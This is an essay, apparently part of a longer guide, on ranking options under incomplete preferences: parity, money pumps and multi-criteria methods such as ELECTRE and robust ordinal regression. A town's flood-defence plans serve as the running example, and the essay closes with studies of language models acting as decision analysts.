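This approach depends mainly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues have doubts about. They regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation but call Caution "a much more demanding assumption". Caution implies that a person should be embarrassed to prefer an uncertain option to a sure one without a proof. They also acknowledge a common objection, that judging an option by its worst case alone is unreasonable.

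Without the Caution axiom, the final ranking can apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set of probabilities than the one behind the justified ranking. In the extreme case, the smaller set has one member and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. For the town, equal weights and the worst-case rule are two ends of one family, and the remaining axioms do not determine which point between them to choose. The larger set is also open to dispute, since Gilboa and colleagues compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics.

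Applying the result to weights also requires an assumption about how utility scales compare. Different probabilities can share a single utility scale, but different weightings are different utility functions, and the unanimity rule doesn't determine how their scales compare. Suppose the advisor rescales the totals under each weighting so that the top plan gets 100 and the bottom plan gets 0. The order of the plans under each weighting stays the same, so the unanimity rule gives the same verdicts. But Wetland's worst case is now 25 and that of Pumps is about 38, so the worst-case rule switches to Pumps. Its original choice of Wetland depended on treating a point as worth the same under every weighting.

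### What the two rankings mean for an advisor

An advisor can use four pairs of numbers to defend "Wall is better than Dykes" to any resident who accepts the scores and the town's agreement about safety. It has no such argument for "Wetland is better than Pumps". If it recommends Wetland anyway, it should say which rule it used and leave the council free to reject that rule. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, the person who is cautious also has to live with the choice, but an advisor that adds Caution on a town's behalf is deciding how cautious the town should be.

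The advisor can also use consistency to check a choice that the council makes on its own. If the council picks Dykes, the advisor can show from what the residents have said that this is a mistake. If it picks Wall, Wetland or Pumps, the advisor may have a view but cannot prove the council wrong. For groups, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) similarly separates the problem of combining the members' preferences from that of completing the resulting ranking.

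The distinction also matters when new information arrives. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) extends the model to a person who learns something before choosing. Under its axioms, the person updates each probability in the set separately and then applies the worst-case rule to the updated set, rather than revising the earlier final ranking.

The same is true when the new information is about weights. Suppose the council later agrees that safety should count for no more than half. The corner at which only safety counts disappears, and the other three remain. Wall still beats Dykes, but Wetland now ranks above Wall, since it ties with Wall at one corner and leads at the other two. Minimax regret switches from Pumps to Wetland, and the best-case rule switches from Wall to Wetland. An advisor that had stored only "Pumps, by minimax regret" could not have worked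 this out. It needs to store the admissible weights and complete the ranking again each time the council has to choose.

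## Is it a mistake to leave two options unranked?

A council that cannot rank Wall and Wetland may have overlooked an answer, or leaving them unranked may cause problems in later choices. Philosophers disagree about why people cannot rank some options, and their explanations suggest different responses.

| Explanation | Is Wall better than Wetland? | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | There is an answer, but nobody has found it | Gather facts or think longer |
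| Incomparability | No, and no other comparison holds either | Take either plan |
| Parity | No, but the plans compare in a fourth way | Commit to one plan, or simply take one |
| Vagueness | Neither definitely yes nor definitely no | Decide where to draw the line |
| Several permissible orderings | The council may prefer either | Adopt one permissible ranking |

People usually settle a tie with a coin toss. But a small improvement to one option should break a tie, so if a member turned down both Wall and the slightly cheaper Wall+, the small improvement test suggests that the options were not tied for that member.

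### Is there a best plan that nobody has found?

If the council can't rank two options because it doesn't know enough, the advisor should help it investigate further. Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that ignorance cannot explain every case. Someone may have no preference between a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and still have none after the tea is slightly improved. The question is only which drink tastes better to this person, so there seems to be nothing left to find out.

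Someone who believes there is always a hidden answer could accept this for drinks but still insist that one of two careers, or one of two flood plans, must be at least as good as the other. Chang replies with a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work in detail and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, so anyone who calls it a mistake must explain why careful people keep making it. This doesn't prove the committee right, but more facts are unlikely to settle how much habitat should count in the flood plans, because the residents already accept the plans' scores.

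### Incomparable, or on a par?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two options can be comparable even if they lack a common unit of measurement. We can judge one better than the other without being able to measure by how much. Incomparability is a stronger condition than lacking a common unit, because it means that no positive relation of value holds between the options.

Joseph Raz, who devised the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, thinks that reasons often leave several options open. *Beyond Rationalism* describes how reason then informs and constrains the will, but the will also plays its own part in the choice. An advisor that followed Raz would rule out Dykes, explain the reasons for each of the other plans, and leave the choice to the council.

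Raz says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang's *Hard Choices* objects that if the want was relevant, the person should already have counted it when comparing the fruit, and if it was irrelevant, bringing it in changes the question. By the same reasoning, an advisor that has already counted the residents' love of the river in the weight on habitat should not count it again as a tie-breaker for Wetland.

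Chang's own explanation is parity, which holds when two options differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. The argument for this fourth relation compares Mozart with Michelangelo:

1. Suppose that neither is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative either.
2. Imagine a series of sculptors running down from Michelangelo to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect.
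3. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable.
4. A small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back up the series, Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable too.
5. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth must.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the fourth step relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap after someone has removed nearly every grain. Chang anticipated the objection and argued that "comparable" is not vague in this way, but Elson thinks that defence fails.

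Parity gives the person choosing more to do than toss a coin. According to Chang, people can commit themselves to some feature of an option and thereby create a new reason to choose it. Residents who committed themselves to living with the river would have a reason to choose Wetland that they lacked before. They could also "drift", which means choosing Wetland for its existing merits without committing to anything. An advisor can describe what a commitment would involve, but on this view the new reason comes from the person who makes it. (Whether an AI may ever settle such a choice itself is a separate matter.)

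### A vague ranking or several permissible ones

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome holds that such gaps are ordinary vagueness. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is definitely less red. Some colours between the red and the purple are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely less red. We could make "redder" precise in many ways, and on the account of vagueness Broome uses, a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Applied to "better", this works like the unanimity rule, but with ways of making the word precise instead of weightings.

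Broome argues for treating value in the same way partly because gaps come in degrees. Sartre's student might have a safer or a more dangerous route to Britain. A safer route strengthens the case for leaving, even if leaving is still not definitely better than staying. If leaving and staying were definitely unranked, every route within the gap would stand in the same relation to staying. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. He also no longer relies on a simpler general argument against definite gaps, because Elson found a counterexample.

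Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that people can settle a vague question by stipulation but cannot settle a hard choice that way. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can just decide where baldness begins. Someone who simply declares investment banking a better career than interior design has not settled how the two careers compare. Chang argues that high stakes don't explain this difference, since hard choices also resist stipulation when a teacher is comparing two children's finger paintings. The argument seems right for the town. If the council passed a motion declaring Wall "better", residents could still sensibly ask whether it was.

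The idea of several permissible orderings fits the flood example most directly. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suppose that people may reasonably weigh criteria in different ways, within limits, and that each way gives a permissible ranking. Under the unanimity rule, one option is better than another if every permissible ranking favours it. When the rankings disagree, the share that favours an option shows how close it comes to being better. They call an option "almost better" if nearly all the rankings favour it.

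If we give all the town's admissible weightings equal consideration, Wall scores higher than Wetland under 45% of them, and Wall+ does so under just over 46%. A small saving therefore strengthens the case for the wall without settling it, which gives Broome the gradation he wants without vagueness. The 45% is a share of the weightings, not the chance that Wall is better, and it would change if some weightings deserved more consideration than others, as Hájek and Rabinowicz allow.

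They also point out that someone who favours vagueness could use the same model by reading each ranking as one way of making "better" precise. An advisor can therefore calculate which plans are unranked without settling the dispute. But it has to be careful about how it explains the result, because "you may reasonably prefer either" and "more facts would settle this" rest on incompatible assumptions.

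### How a gap can cost money

The best-known argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than they started. Suppose the town has a contract for Wall+.

1. Another firm offers to replace the contract with one for Wetland. The council has no preference between the two and accepts.
2. The first contractor then offers to replace Wetland with Wall. The council has no preference here either, and accepts again.
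3. The town now has Wall. It could have kept Wall+, which is the same wall at a lower price.

The council never swapped a plan for one it liked less. Yet it has ended up with a dominated option.

This is a weaker argument than the money pump against the stamp collector's cyclic preferences. The collector prefers the new stamp at every step, so acting on those preferences leads to the loss. The council's preferences allow each swap but don't require it. If the council followed Bewley's rule of inertia and gave up the status quo only for something it preferred, it would keep Wall+ and lose nothing. The loss comes from combining a gap in preferences with a policy of accepting swaps between unranked options.

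The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a higher standard in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A money-pump argument must show that someone who breaks the supposed requirement, but is otherwise rational, would in some situation pay for what they could have kept for free, even knowing in advance what choices they would face. Gustafsson gets from "might lose" to "would lose" by using principles of precaution, roughly that people should stay out of a situation in which they could make themselves worse off if they have nothing to gain by entering it.

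Critics find this kind of precaution hard to accept when the person fully controls the later choice. A council that knows both offers are coming can compare the three possible results, see that Wall is worse than Wall+, and plan to finish with either Wall+ or Wetland. If it takes Wetland, it only has to decline the second offer. Critics therefore see no reason for the council to refuse Wetland just because it might later foolishly accept the second offer.

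*There are no coherence theorems* turns this reply into a rule against choosing any option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, the council would refuse Wall after giving up Wall+. Following the rule never has to make people act against their preferences. The council, for example, doesn't prefer Wall to Wetland, so refusing Wall doesn't go against its preferences.

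The essay also disputes a common argument for needing a utility function, which is that theorems show that anyone who cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. It goes through the theorems that people cite and finds that none of them shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that a person's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these is completeness, so the theorem doesn't show what would happen to someone whose preferences are incomplete.

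Some critics answer that a council with a good memory will look as if it had a complete ranking. They are partly right, because a council that takes Wetland and then refuses Wall acts just like one that prefers Wetland to both walls. But it has not formed that preference, and the council could return to Wall+ without breaking the rule if the original contractor offered it again.

### When may earlier choices bind later ones?

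The rule about options already turned down uses past choices to constrain later ones, and Broome doubts that they always do. In one of Broome's examples, the student wrongly turns down a good chance to leave France and then gets a slightly worse one that is still definitely better than staying. The student should obviously take it. The town could be in the same position if the council gives up Wall+ for Wetland, the discount expires, and the council then agrees that only safety matters. Wall would then be the best plan it could get, and refusing it because Wall+ was once available would leave the town with a plan it now considers worse.

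If nothing of this kind has happened, Broome thinks the two swaps cannot both be right. In the flood example, a weighting that strictly favoured both would rank Wetland above Wall+ and Wall above Wetland, and so Wall above Wall+, which no admissible weighting does. The first swap is wrong on some admissible weightings and the second is wrong on others. So on Broome's view the council has definitely made a wrong choice, although there may be no definite answer about which swap it was.

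Chang draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. Someone picks interior design over investment banking, then switches to the same banking job after it has lost its year-end bonus. Chang regards this as rationally permissible because people need room to change direction, and hard choices are where they may do so even at some loss.

The disagreement matters less for advisors than for the people they advise. Chang's defence applies to a person who is changing the direction of their own life, so it does not justify an advisor recommending Wetland on Monday and Wall on Friday when the council has changed nothing in between.

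This kind of loss can happen even when most residents support each step. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that a series of steps, each favoured by most rankings, can end in something that every ranking places below the starting point. Ana, Ben and Cleo can produce such a series if each of them ranks Wall+ immediately above Wall. Starting from Wall+, Ben and Cleo vote to switch to Pumps, then Ana and Ben vote to switch to Wetland, and finally Ana and Cleo vote to switch to Wall. The residents end up with Wall, although all three prefer Wall+.

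### Gambles over unranked prizes

Gaps in a ranking cause a different problem when chance decides which option a person gets. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduces this puzzle, called "opaque sweetening". In a version for the town, the council must sign with one of two contractors before a fair draw decides who builds what. One contractor, North, offers a small discount. Wetland with this discount is Wetland+, which has an affordability of 62 instead of 60.

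| Contractor | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| North (discount) | Wall+ | Wetland+ |
| South (full price) | Wetland | Wall |

One natural principle is to compare the chances that each contract offers. Both give an even chance of a wall or a wetland, and North is cheaper, so the council should sign with North. North also has the higher expected overall score under every admissible weighting that gives affordability any weight, because its expected affordability score is two points higher and the other two expected scores are the same.

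Another natural principle is to compare the options under each result of the draw. The council has no preference between Wall+ and Wetland if the coin lands heads, or between Wetland+ and Wall if it lands tails. It therefore already knows that it would have no preference between North and South once it saw the result, so it seems that it should not prefer North beforehand.

A third contractor, East, would build the same plan as North after either result, but without the discount. North is therefore better than East whatever the result. East and South offer the same chances of the same plans, so they seem equally good. If they are exactly equally good, North must also be better than South. Anyone who denies this conclusion must reject one of these steps.

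*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it accepts the "never worse" principle. It also argues that this violation exposes people to a more serious money pump than the one used to argue for completeness. *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints. Since an advisor has to give up at least one plausible principle, recommending North seems the better policy, because it keeps transitivity and the advisor can defend it under every weighting. The advisor should still warn the council that it may not, once the draw is over, prefer what it got to what South would have built.

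The principle that favours North can also give people a reason to fill a gap in advance. Suppose the town has settled on a plan and will be offered one of two alterations, with equal odds:

- A higher bank would add 10 points for safety and take away 14 for habitat.
- A lower bank would take away 4 points for safety and add 20 for habitat.

The council has no preference between accepting and refusing either alteration, because each is an improvement under some admissible weights and a loss under others. If it refuses whenever it has no preference, its scores never change. If it commits beforehand to accept whichever alteration comes up, it gains an average of 3 points for safety and 3 for habitat. The council would then act as if it had settled on a single set of weights, such as 70% on safety and 30% on habitat, under which both alterations are improvements.

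This is a better argument for completing preferences than the money pump, since avoiding dominated trades is not enough to secure the gain. But it doesn't determine how to complete them. If affordability gets no weight, any weight on safety between about 58% and 83% would lead the council to accept both alterations. The argument also depends on judging a policy by its average result before the draw. A resident who cares only about safety will be worse off if the lower bank comes up, and may reasonably ask whether the town will face enough such choices for the gains to balance the losses.

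### What an advisor should correct

If the council lacks information, the advisor can supply it. On the other explanations, a gap need not be a mistake. The money pump argument doesn't show otherwise, because people can avoid the loss without ranking the options. An advisor therefore has no good reason to press a resident to prefer Wall or Wetland just to make the resident's answers complete. It can point out when committing to a policy in advance would do better on average, and let the council decide whether to commit.

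A series of recommendations that leads from Wall+ to Wall is a mistake if nothing has changed along the way. To avoid it, the advisor needs a record of the options the council has turned down and whether they are still available. Before recommending a swap, it should check whether the new plan is worse than any of those options. If so, it should name the better plan and ask what has changed. Wall may be a sensible choice if the council has learned something, changed its mind or lost the earlier offer. An advisor without this record could give a good argument for each swap without noticing that the town had paid more for the same wall.

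## What can multi-criteria decision analysis recommend without agreed trade-offs?

Councils and government agencies often have to choose between plans when nobody can say how much habitat a little extra safety is worth. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for such choices. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* lists applications including choosing a highway route in France and managing nuclear waste in Belgium. Several of these methods can produce a shortlist or a partial ranking from much less information than a utility function requires. Researchers have recently begun to use language models in the role of the analyst.

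### Finding preferences or helping to build them

In *Two conceptions of decision aiding*, Roy (2010) distinguishes a positivist and a constructivist view of the analyst's task. On the positivist view, the decision maker already has preferences, and the analyst should describe them accurately and find the decision that best satisfies them. On the constructivist view, the analyst helps the decision maker form preferences.

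According to *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), a constructivist analyst need not assume that a best decision exists and could be proved best given enough time, or that preferences are stable facts independent of the analyst's model. Instead, the analyst builds the model with the decision maker and reports results in the form "if you accept these working hypotheses, then this follows".

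The two views set different standards for an AI advisor. If the council has a settled but unspoken preference for Wetland, an advisor that recommends Pumps is wrong. If the council has no such preference, there is no true ranking for the advisor to miss, though it can still make an arithmetic mistake or hide a hypothesis. The risk then is that the advisor may build its own priorities into the model. Roy and Bouyssou, in *Decision-aid*, warn that the way an analyst formulates the questions can disturb what the analyst wants to observe. Roy considers the two views compatible, and an advisor will probably need both, since a council may know exactly what it thinks about safety and have no view on habitat.

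### Weights as exchange rates

The most common method is the weighted sum, in which the weights work as exchange rates. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and affordability 0.25, one extra point of safety makes up for losing two points of affordability, whatever the plan's other scores. A more general version, the additive value function, first converts each score into a value, so that the first 10 points of safety can be worth more than the last 10. Roy and Bouyssou point out that this approach doesn't allow options to be incomparable, so it requires detailed information about trade-offs, which the town doesn't have.

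Figueira and colleagues also object that small gains can add up to hide a large loss. They compare two options on four equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 10:

| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| B | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

A wins by 0.025 points, although it is far behind on the fourth criterion. If B scored 7.5 instead of 7.3 on the third, B would win. Few real scores are accurate enough to support a choice that depends on a difference of 0.2.

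### ELECTRE: votes and vetoes

Roy developed the ELECTRE methods in France from the late 1960s, after analysts had run into practical difficulties with value functions. In the simplest version, ELECTRE I, each criterion has a number of votes instead of an exchange rate. The advisor tests the claim "A is at least as good as B" for every ordered pair of options. If the claim passes both of the following tests, A outranks B:

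- Concordance: the criteria on which A scores at least as high as B must together hold a large enough share of the votes.
- No veto: A must not trail B too badly on any single criterion. A deficit that reaches the veto threshold blocks the claim, however many votes support it.

If A outranks B but B does not outrank A, the advisor treats A as preferred. If each outranks the other, the advisor is indifferent between them. If neither outranks the other, ELECTRE analysts call the pair incomparable and accept this as a proper result. Figueira and colleagues define incomparability as the absence of clear and positive reasons for any other verdict.

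Suppose the council gives safety 0.4 of the votes and affordability and habitat 0.3 each. It sets the concordance threshold at 0.6 and the veto threshold at 40 points. Wetland and Pumps both outrank Dykes unanimously, since they score higher on everything, and Dykes gets no votes against either. The other claims come out as follows:

| Claim: "at least as good as" | Votes for | Largest deficit | Result |
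|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland against Wall | 0.6 | 30 (safety) | Accepted |
| Wall against Wetland | 0.4 | 70 (habitat) | Rejected |
| Pumps against Wall | 0.6 | 20 (safety) | Accepted |
| Wall against Pumps | 0.4 | 35 (affordability) | Rejected |
| Pumps against Wetland | 0.7 | 50 (habitat) | Vetoed |
| Wetland against Pumps | 0.3 | 10 (safety) | Rejected |
| Dykes against Wall | 0.6 | 40 (safety) | Vetoed |
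| Wall against Dykes | 0.4 | 20 (affordability) | Rejected |

Wetland and Pumps each outrank Wall and Dykes, and neither outranks the other. Pumps has 70% of the votes against Wetland, but its habitat score is 50 points lower, so the veto prevents it from outranking Wetland.

To get a shortlist, the advisor looks for a set of options that do not outrank one another but that between them outrank everything else. Here the set is Wetland and Pumps. (If options outrank one another in a circle, the advisor first has to merge them.)

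This shortlist leaves out Wall, which survived the unanimity rule. ELECTRE ignores the size of a lead unless it is large enough to trigger a veto. Wall leads Wetland by 30 points on safety and Pumps by 20, but each lead gets it the same 0.4 of the votes as a one-point lead would, and raising its safety score from 90 to 95 would not help.

ELECTRE leaves Wall and Dykes unranked, even though Wall has a higher weighted total under every admissible weighting. Only the veto stops Dykes from outranking Wall, and Dykes's deficit exactly equals the veto threshold. Roy and Bouyssou treat a deficit equal to the threshold as a veto, but Dias and Clímaco (2002), in *Exploring the consequences of imprecise information in choice problems using ELECTRE*, require the deficit to exceed it. Under their definition, Dykes would outrank Wall.

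The residents agreed that safety should "count at least as much" as either of the other criteria. In a weighted sum, this means that a point of safety is worth at least as much as a point of either other criterion. In ELECTRE, it means that safety has at least as many votes as either one, which does not determine how many points of habitat a point of safety is worth. Roy and Bouyssou note that the "importance" of a criterion has meaning only within a particular method. An advisor should therefore find out what the residents meant before turning their statement into weights.

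### Learning from example judgements

People often find it easier to compare two concrete plans than to state weights. In ordinal regression, the analyst asks for a few such comparisons and works backwards to value functions that reproduce them. Older versions picked one of these functions, although many others would have fitted equally well. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) introduced UTA-GMS, a method that keeps every function compatible with the comparisons. This approach, now known as robust ordinal regression, produces two relations. Plan A is necessarily at least as good as plan B if every compatible function scores A at least as high as B, which is the unanimity rule again. A is possibly at least as good as B if at least one compatible function scores it at least as high.

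There are usually infinitely many compatible functions, so the advisor cannot check each one. Instead, it uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the values of the scores on each criterion. The constraints require that a higher score is never worth less than a lower one, that total value runs from 0 to 1, and that every option the person preferred has a higher total value than the option it was preferred to. For each pair of options A and B, the advisor finds the smallest and largest possible values of U(A) − U(B), where U is total value. If the smallest is zero or more, A is necessarily at least as good as B. If the largest is zero or more, A is possibly at least as good as B.

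With weighted sums, the flood example works like this:

1. Before anyone has said anything, the necessary relation contains only what dominance settles, namely that Wetland and Pumps are better than Dykes.
2. The town's agreement about safety adds that Wall is better than Dykes. Wetland's lead over Wall can still be anything from −30 to about +23 points, so each is possibly better than the other.
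3. The advisor asks about two schemes in neighbouring towns. One scores 60, 50 and 50 for safety, affordability and habitat, and the other 50, 60 and 60. The council prefers the second.
4. That judgement implies that affordability and habitat together count for more than safety, so the weight on safety must be below one half. The smallest possible lead of Wetland over Wall is now just above zero, and so is that of Pumps over Wall.

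With one judgement about two schemes that the town cannot build, the necessary relation now ranks five of the six pairs of flood plans, up from three. The same judgement removes "Wall is at least as good as Wetland" and "Wall is at least as good as Pumps" from the possible relation. Greco and colleagues prove that each new judgement that dominance had not already settled adds at least one pair to the necessary relation and removes at least one from the possible relation, so the two relations move closer together. Only Wetland and Pumps are still unranked against each other, and the council may decide to stop there.

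Step 4 assumes that every point of safety is worth the same. UTA-GMS does not require this, so a council could see little difference between safety scores of 50 and 60 but a huge one between 60 and 90, perhaps because the hospital stays dry only at a score near 90. Such a council could prefer the second scheme and still prefer Wall to Wetland. The same judgement would therefore support fewer conclusions under the wider set of functions that UTA-GMS allows. An advisor that uses weighted sums can draw more conclusions from each answer, but some of them depend on its own assumption that every point is worth the same.

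Sometimes no function fits all of the person's judgements. Greco and colleagues give three possible reasons: the person's preferences may not be additive, the person may have made a mistake, or the preferences may be unstable or depend on a criterion that the model leaves out. The advisor can search for the smallest sets of judgements whose removal would restore consistency, and show them to the person. If the person would rather keep every judgement, the advisor can instead allow a limited total error, but then at least one stated preference will no longer hold for every function. The search is probably the most useful part of the method for a person who contradicts themselves, because it identifies which answers conflict and lets the person decide which to withdraw.

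Robust ordinal regression also works without value functions. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński's *Robust Ordinal Regression for Outranking Methods* applies it to ELECTRE by keeping every combination of voting weights and thresholds that fits the person's examples.

### Counting the weights that favour each plan

A plan counts as "possibly better" whether it wins under nearly all the admissible weightings or hardly any. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis distinguishes these cases. The advisor draws a large sample of admissible weightings, ranks the plans under each, and counts how often each plan takes each place. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) defines two of the main outputs. The rank acceptability index is the share of weightings that put a plan in a given place, and the pairwise winning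 index is the share that put one plan above another.

If every weighting that fits the town's agreement counts equally, the results are as follows. Dykes always comes last.

| Plan | First | Second | Third | Average weights when first (safety, affordability, habitat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 48% | 17% | 35% | 51%, 19%, 30% |
| Wall | 39% | 21% | 40% | 76%, 14%, 11% |
| Pumps | 13% | 62% | 26% | 54%, 39%, 7% |

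The final column gives what analysts call the central weight vector. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes it as the preferences of a typical decision maker who ranks the option first. The advisor can use it to show residents which priorities each plan suits, instead of asking them for weights and then naming a plan. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) presents this as one of the method's uses. A resident who has never thought in percentages may still be able to tell that three quarters of the weight on safety is too much.

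Like the earlier 45% for Wall against Wetland, the 48% is a share of weightings, not the probability that a plan is best. It is also not the share of residents who favour Wetland, since most of the weightings may not match any resident's priorities. It does not measure how much better Wetland is.

The percentages also depend on how the advisor draws the sample. Suppose it first draws the weight on safety, with every value between one third and 1 equally likely, and then divides the rest at random in any way the agreement allows. Wall now comes first 54% of the time, Wetland 39% and Pumps 7%. The leader has changed although the residents have said nothing new and both methods seem to treat all the weights equally. By contrast, "Wall is better than Dykes" holds under either method.

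Arcidiacono and colleagues agree that the usual assumption that all weightings are equally probable may be wrong, and they try to infer the probabilities from the person's answers. "I definitely prefer A to B" rules out some weightings, while "I have a certain tendency to prefer A to B" makes some weightings more probable than others. This is a sensible way to use people's half-formed opinions. But if a resident has no leaning between Wall and Wetland, the method still has to assign the probabilities somehow, and the resulting percentage reflects the resident's own view no better than before.

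Dias and Clímaco consider treating a conclusion as approximately robust if it holds for, say, 95% of the admissible values. They add that decision makers should see which values are being ignored, since they might consider those the most adequate. If an advisor dropped Pumps because it wins under only 13% of the weightings, it would drop the first choice of a resident who cares mainly about safety and cost.

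### Is the shortlist an accident of the thresholds?

Critics have long complained that the numbers in ELECTRE are arbitrary, and the flood example supports them. If the council raises the concordance threshold from 0.6 to 0.65, nothing outranks Wall any more, and the shortlist grows to Wall, Wetland and Pumps. If it instead raises only the veto threshold, from 40 to 55 points, Pumps outranks every other plan and is the only one left.

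Bouyssou replies that it makes little sense to look for the "true" values, because the decision maker is often an abstract body such as a state or a firm, and its preferences may be only partly formed. The values are a convention that helps people structure their preferences, and the analyst should set them by asking about imaginary but realistic options. To set a veto on habitat, for example, the advisor could ask the council to compare two plans. The first is better on safety and affordability but has one of the worst possible habitat scores, and the second has one of the best. If the council accepts that the first plan is at least as good, habitat needs no veto. If not, the advisor narrows the gap in habitat scores until the council accepts, and sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

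Bouyssou also insists that a thorough robustness analysis should come before any recommendation. For the town, the advisor can keep both thresholds fixed and vary the votes across every allocation that fits the residents' agreement about safety. Wetland and Pumps outrank Wall only if safety has no more than 0.4 of the votes, which is true of 4% of the possible allocations if all of them count equally. In about 48% of cases the shortlist contains Wall, Wetland and Pumps, and in another 48%, where safety has at least 0.6 of the votes, it contains Wall and Wetland. The council's choice of 0.4 therefore removed Wall. Wetland is on the shortlist in every case, which the advisor can report with some confidence, at least for these thresholds.

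Even a shortlist that never changes can mislead. In a four-option example from Dias and Clímaco, option A was on the shortlist for all five sets of votes they tried, although option B outranked A every time and A never outranked B. B was left off the shortlist because option C outranked it, while a veto prevented C from outranking A. Dias and Clímaco conclude that analysts should look for robust comparisons between pairs of options, which are also easier to explain than a robust shortlist.

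Another common criticism of most ELECTRE methods is rank reversal, which means that adding or removing one option can change how two others compare. Figueira and colleagues reply that a comparison that can be reversed this way was never robust, and that a stable result is not necessarily meaningful. They defend cycles in a similar way. The methods treat criteria like voters, so majorities of criteria can form a cycle, as those of Ana, Ben and Cleo did. With 25 voters and 11 candidates, the chance of such a paradox is about 50%. These replies are reasonable if the analyst presents the result as something to discuss. They are much weaker if an advisor only announces a winner, because the council could not tell that the winner depended on a plan it had already rejected.

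Different methods can also disagree. Roy and Bouyssou (1986), in *Comparison of two decision-aid models*, treated the same nuclear siting problem with a utility model and with ELECTRE III, a later version of ELECTRE that grades how credible each outranking claim is. For the town, weighted sums keep Wall, but ELECTRE removes it under the council's original settings. The methods differ because a weighted sum lets a large gain in safety make up for losses elsewhere and ELECTRE does not, so their disagreement does not mean that either is wrong. The council can have a view on whether safety should make up for other losses even if it has none on the weights, so the advisor should ask before choosing a method. ELECTRE may not suit this town anyway, because the town has only three criteria. Figueira and colleagues say that the method works best with more than five, and a "majority" of three is rather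 crude.

### Language models as the analyst

Since 2025, several systems have used a language model for part or all of this work. Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, report that language models can reach the level of human experts. They asked models to rate suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality in categories such as "good" or "poor". Off-the-shelf models got about 60% of the ratings right. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step raised this to about 70%, and fine-tuning on 500 examples raised it to about 95%.

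The correct answers for the suppliers come from a formula. Wang and colleagues derived its weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), in which people compare criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, combined with a fuzzy scoring method. Profit margin gets 56.5% of the weight, delivery 26.2%, shipping mode 11.8% and market 5.5%. A model given enough suppliers labelled this way can learn to reproduce the labels, and the high score shows that it did, not that profit should count for twice as much as delivery. In the published table, late delivery carries more weight than delivery on time (7.5% against 4.5%). If those weights are points added to a supplier's score, as they seem to be, a model that preferred punctual suppliers would have been less accurate.

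The other two datasets already included ratings, and the one on customer satisfaction is synthetic. In all three tasks, the answer key fixes the trade-offs before the test begins, so the 95% measures how well a model can imitate a known set of priorities. Such imitation is useful to a firm that wants to apply its settled policy to thousands of suppliers. A council whose members cannot agree on how much habitat should count has no answer key, and a model fine-tuned on another town's decisions would apply that town's priorities with no indication that it was doing so.

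Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, look at the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Their models choose the criteria, compare them in pairs, calculate weights and score the options. To build a benchmark, they had an expert in multi-criteria methods train ten pairs of law students to do the same for legal questions. Each pair of students worked on two of five topics, producing 20 sets of annotations in total. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of these because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons too inconsistent. Discarding them makes sense for a benchmark, but an advisor to a divided or undecided council would have to deal with answers like these.

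Instructions to follow the whole AHP procedure had mixed effects on accuracy in a collection of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73% to 78%, and a version with several automatically created agents reached 82%, but a small Llama model fell from 68% to 53%. These figures again measure agreement with existing correct answers, so they can show whether AHP helps a model reason about the law, but not whether the weights it produces reflect any stakeholder's preferences.

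The most informative of these experiments for an undecided stakeholder is in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), where people disagreed with the reference answers. A person described in ordinary language what they wanted from a flight, a pair of headphones or a university exam timetable, then ranked the 11 to 16 most relevant options. One version of the system turns the description into weights, finds the top option, and asks the language model to criticise that option and adjust the weights. Another runs a tournament in which the model picks winners from small batches. Both tended to beat simple baselines, such as weighting all numerical criteria equally.

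Jovine and colleagues also gave the descriptions to other people, four for each task, and asked them to choose. Their top choices were sometimes very close to the original person's, but many were not on that person's list at all. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the most likely explanation is that a paragraph about one's priorities fits many different rankings, much as the town's sentence about safety fits many weights. A system that returns a single flight has guessed at the preferences the description leaves open. Jovine and colleagues suggest that future systems could return a set of options that covers the different preferences a description might express.

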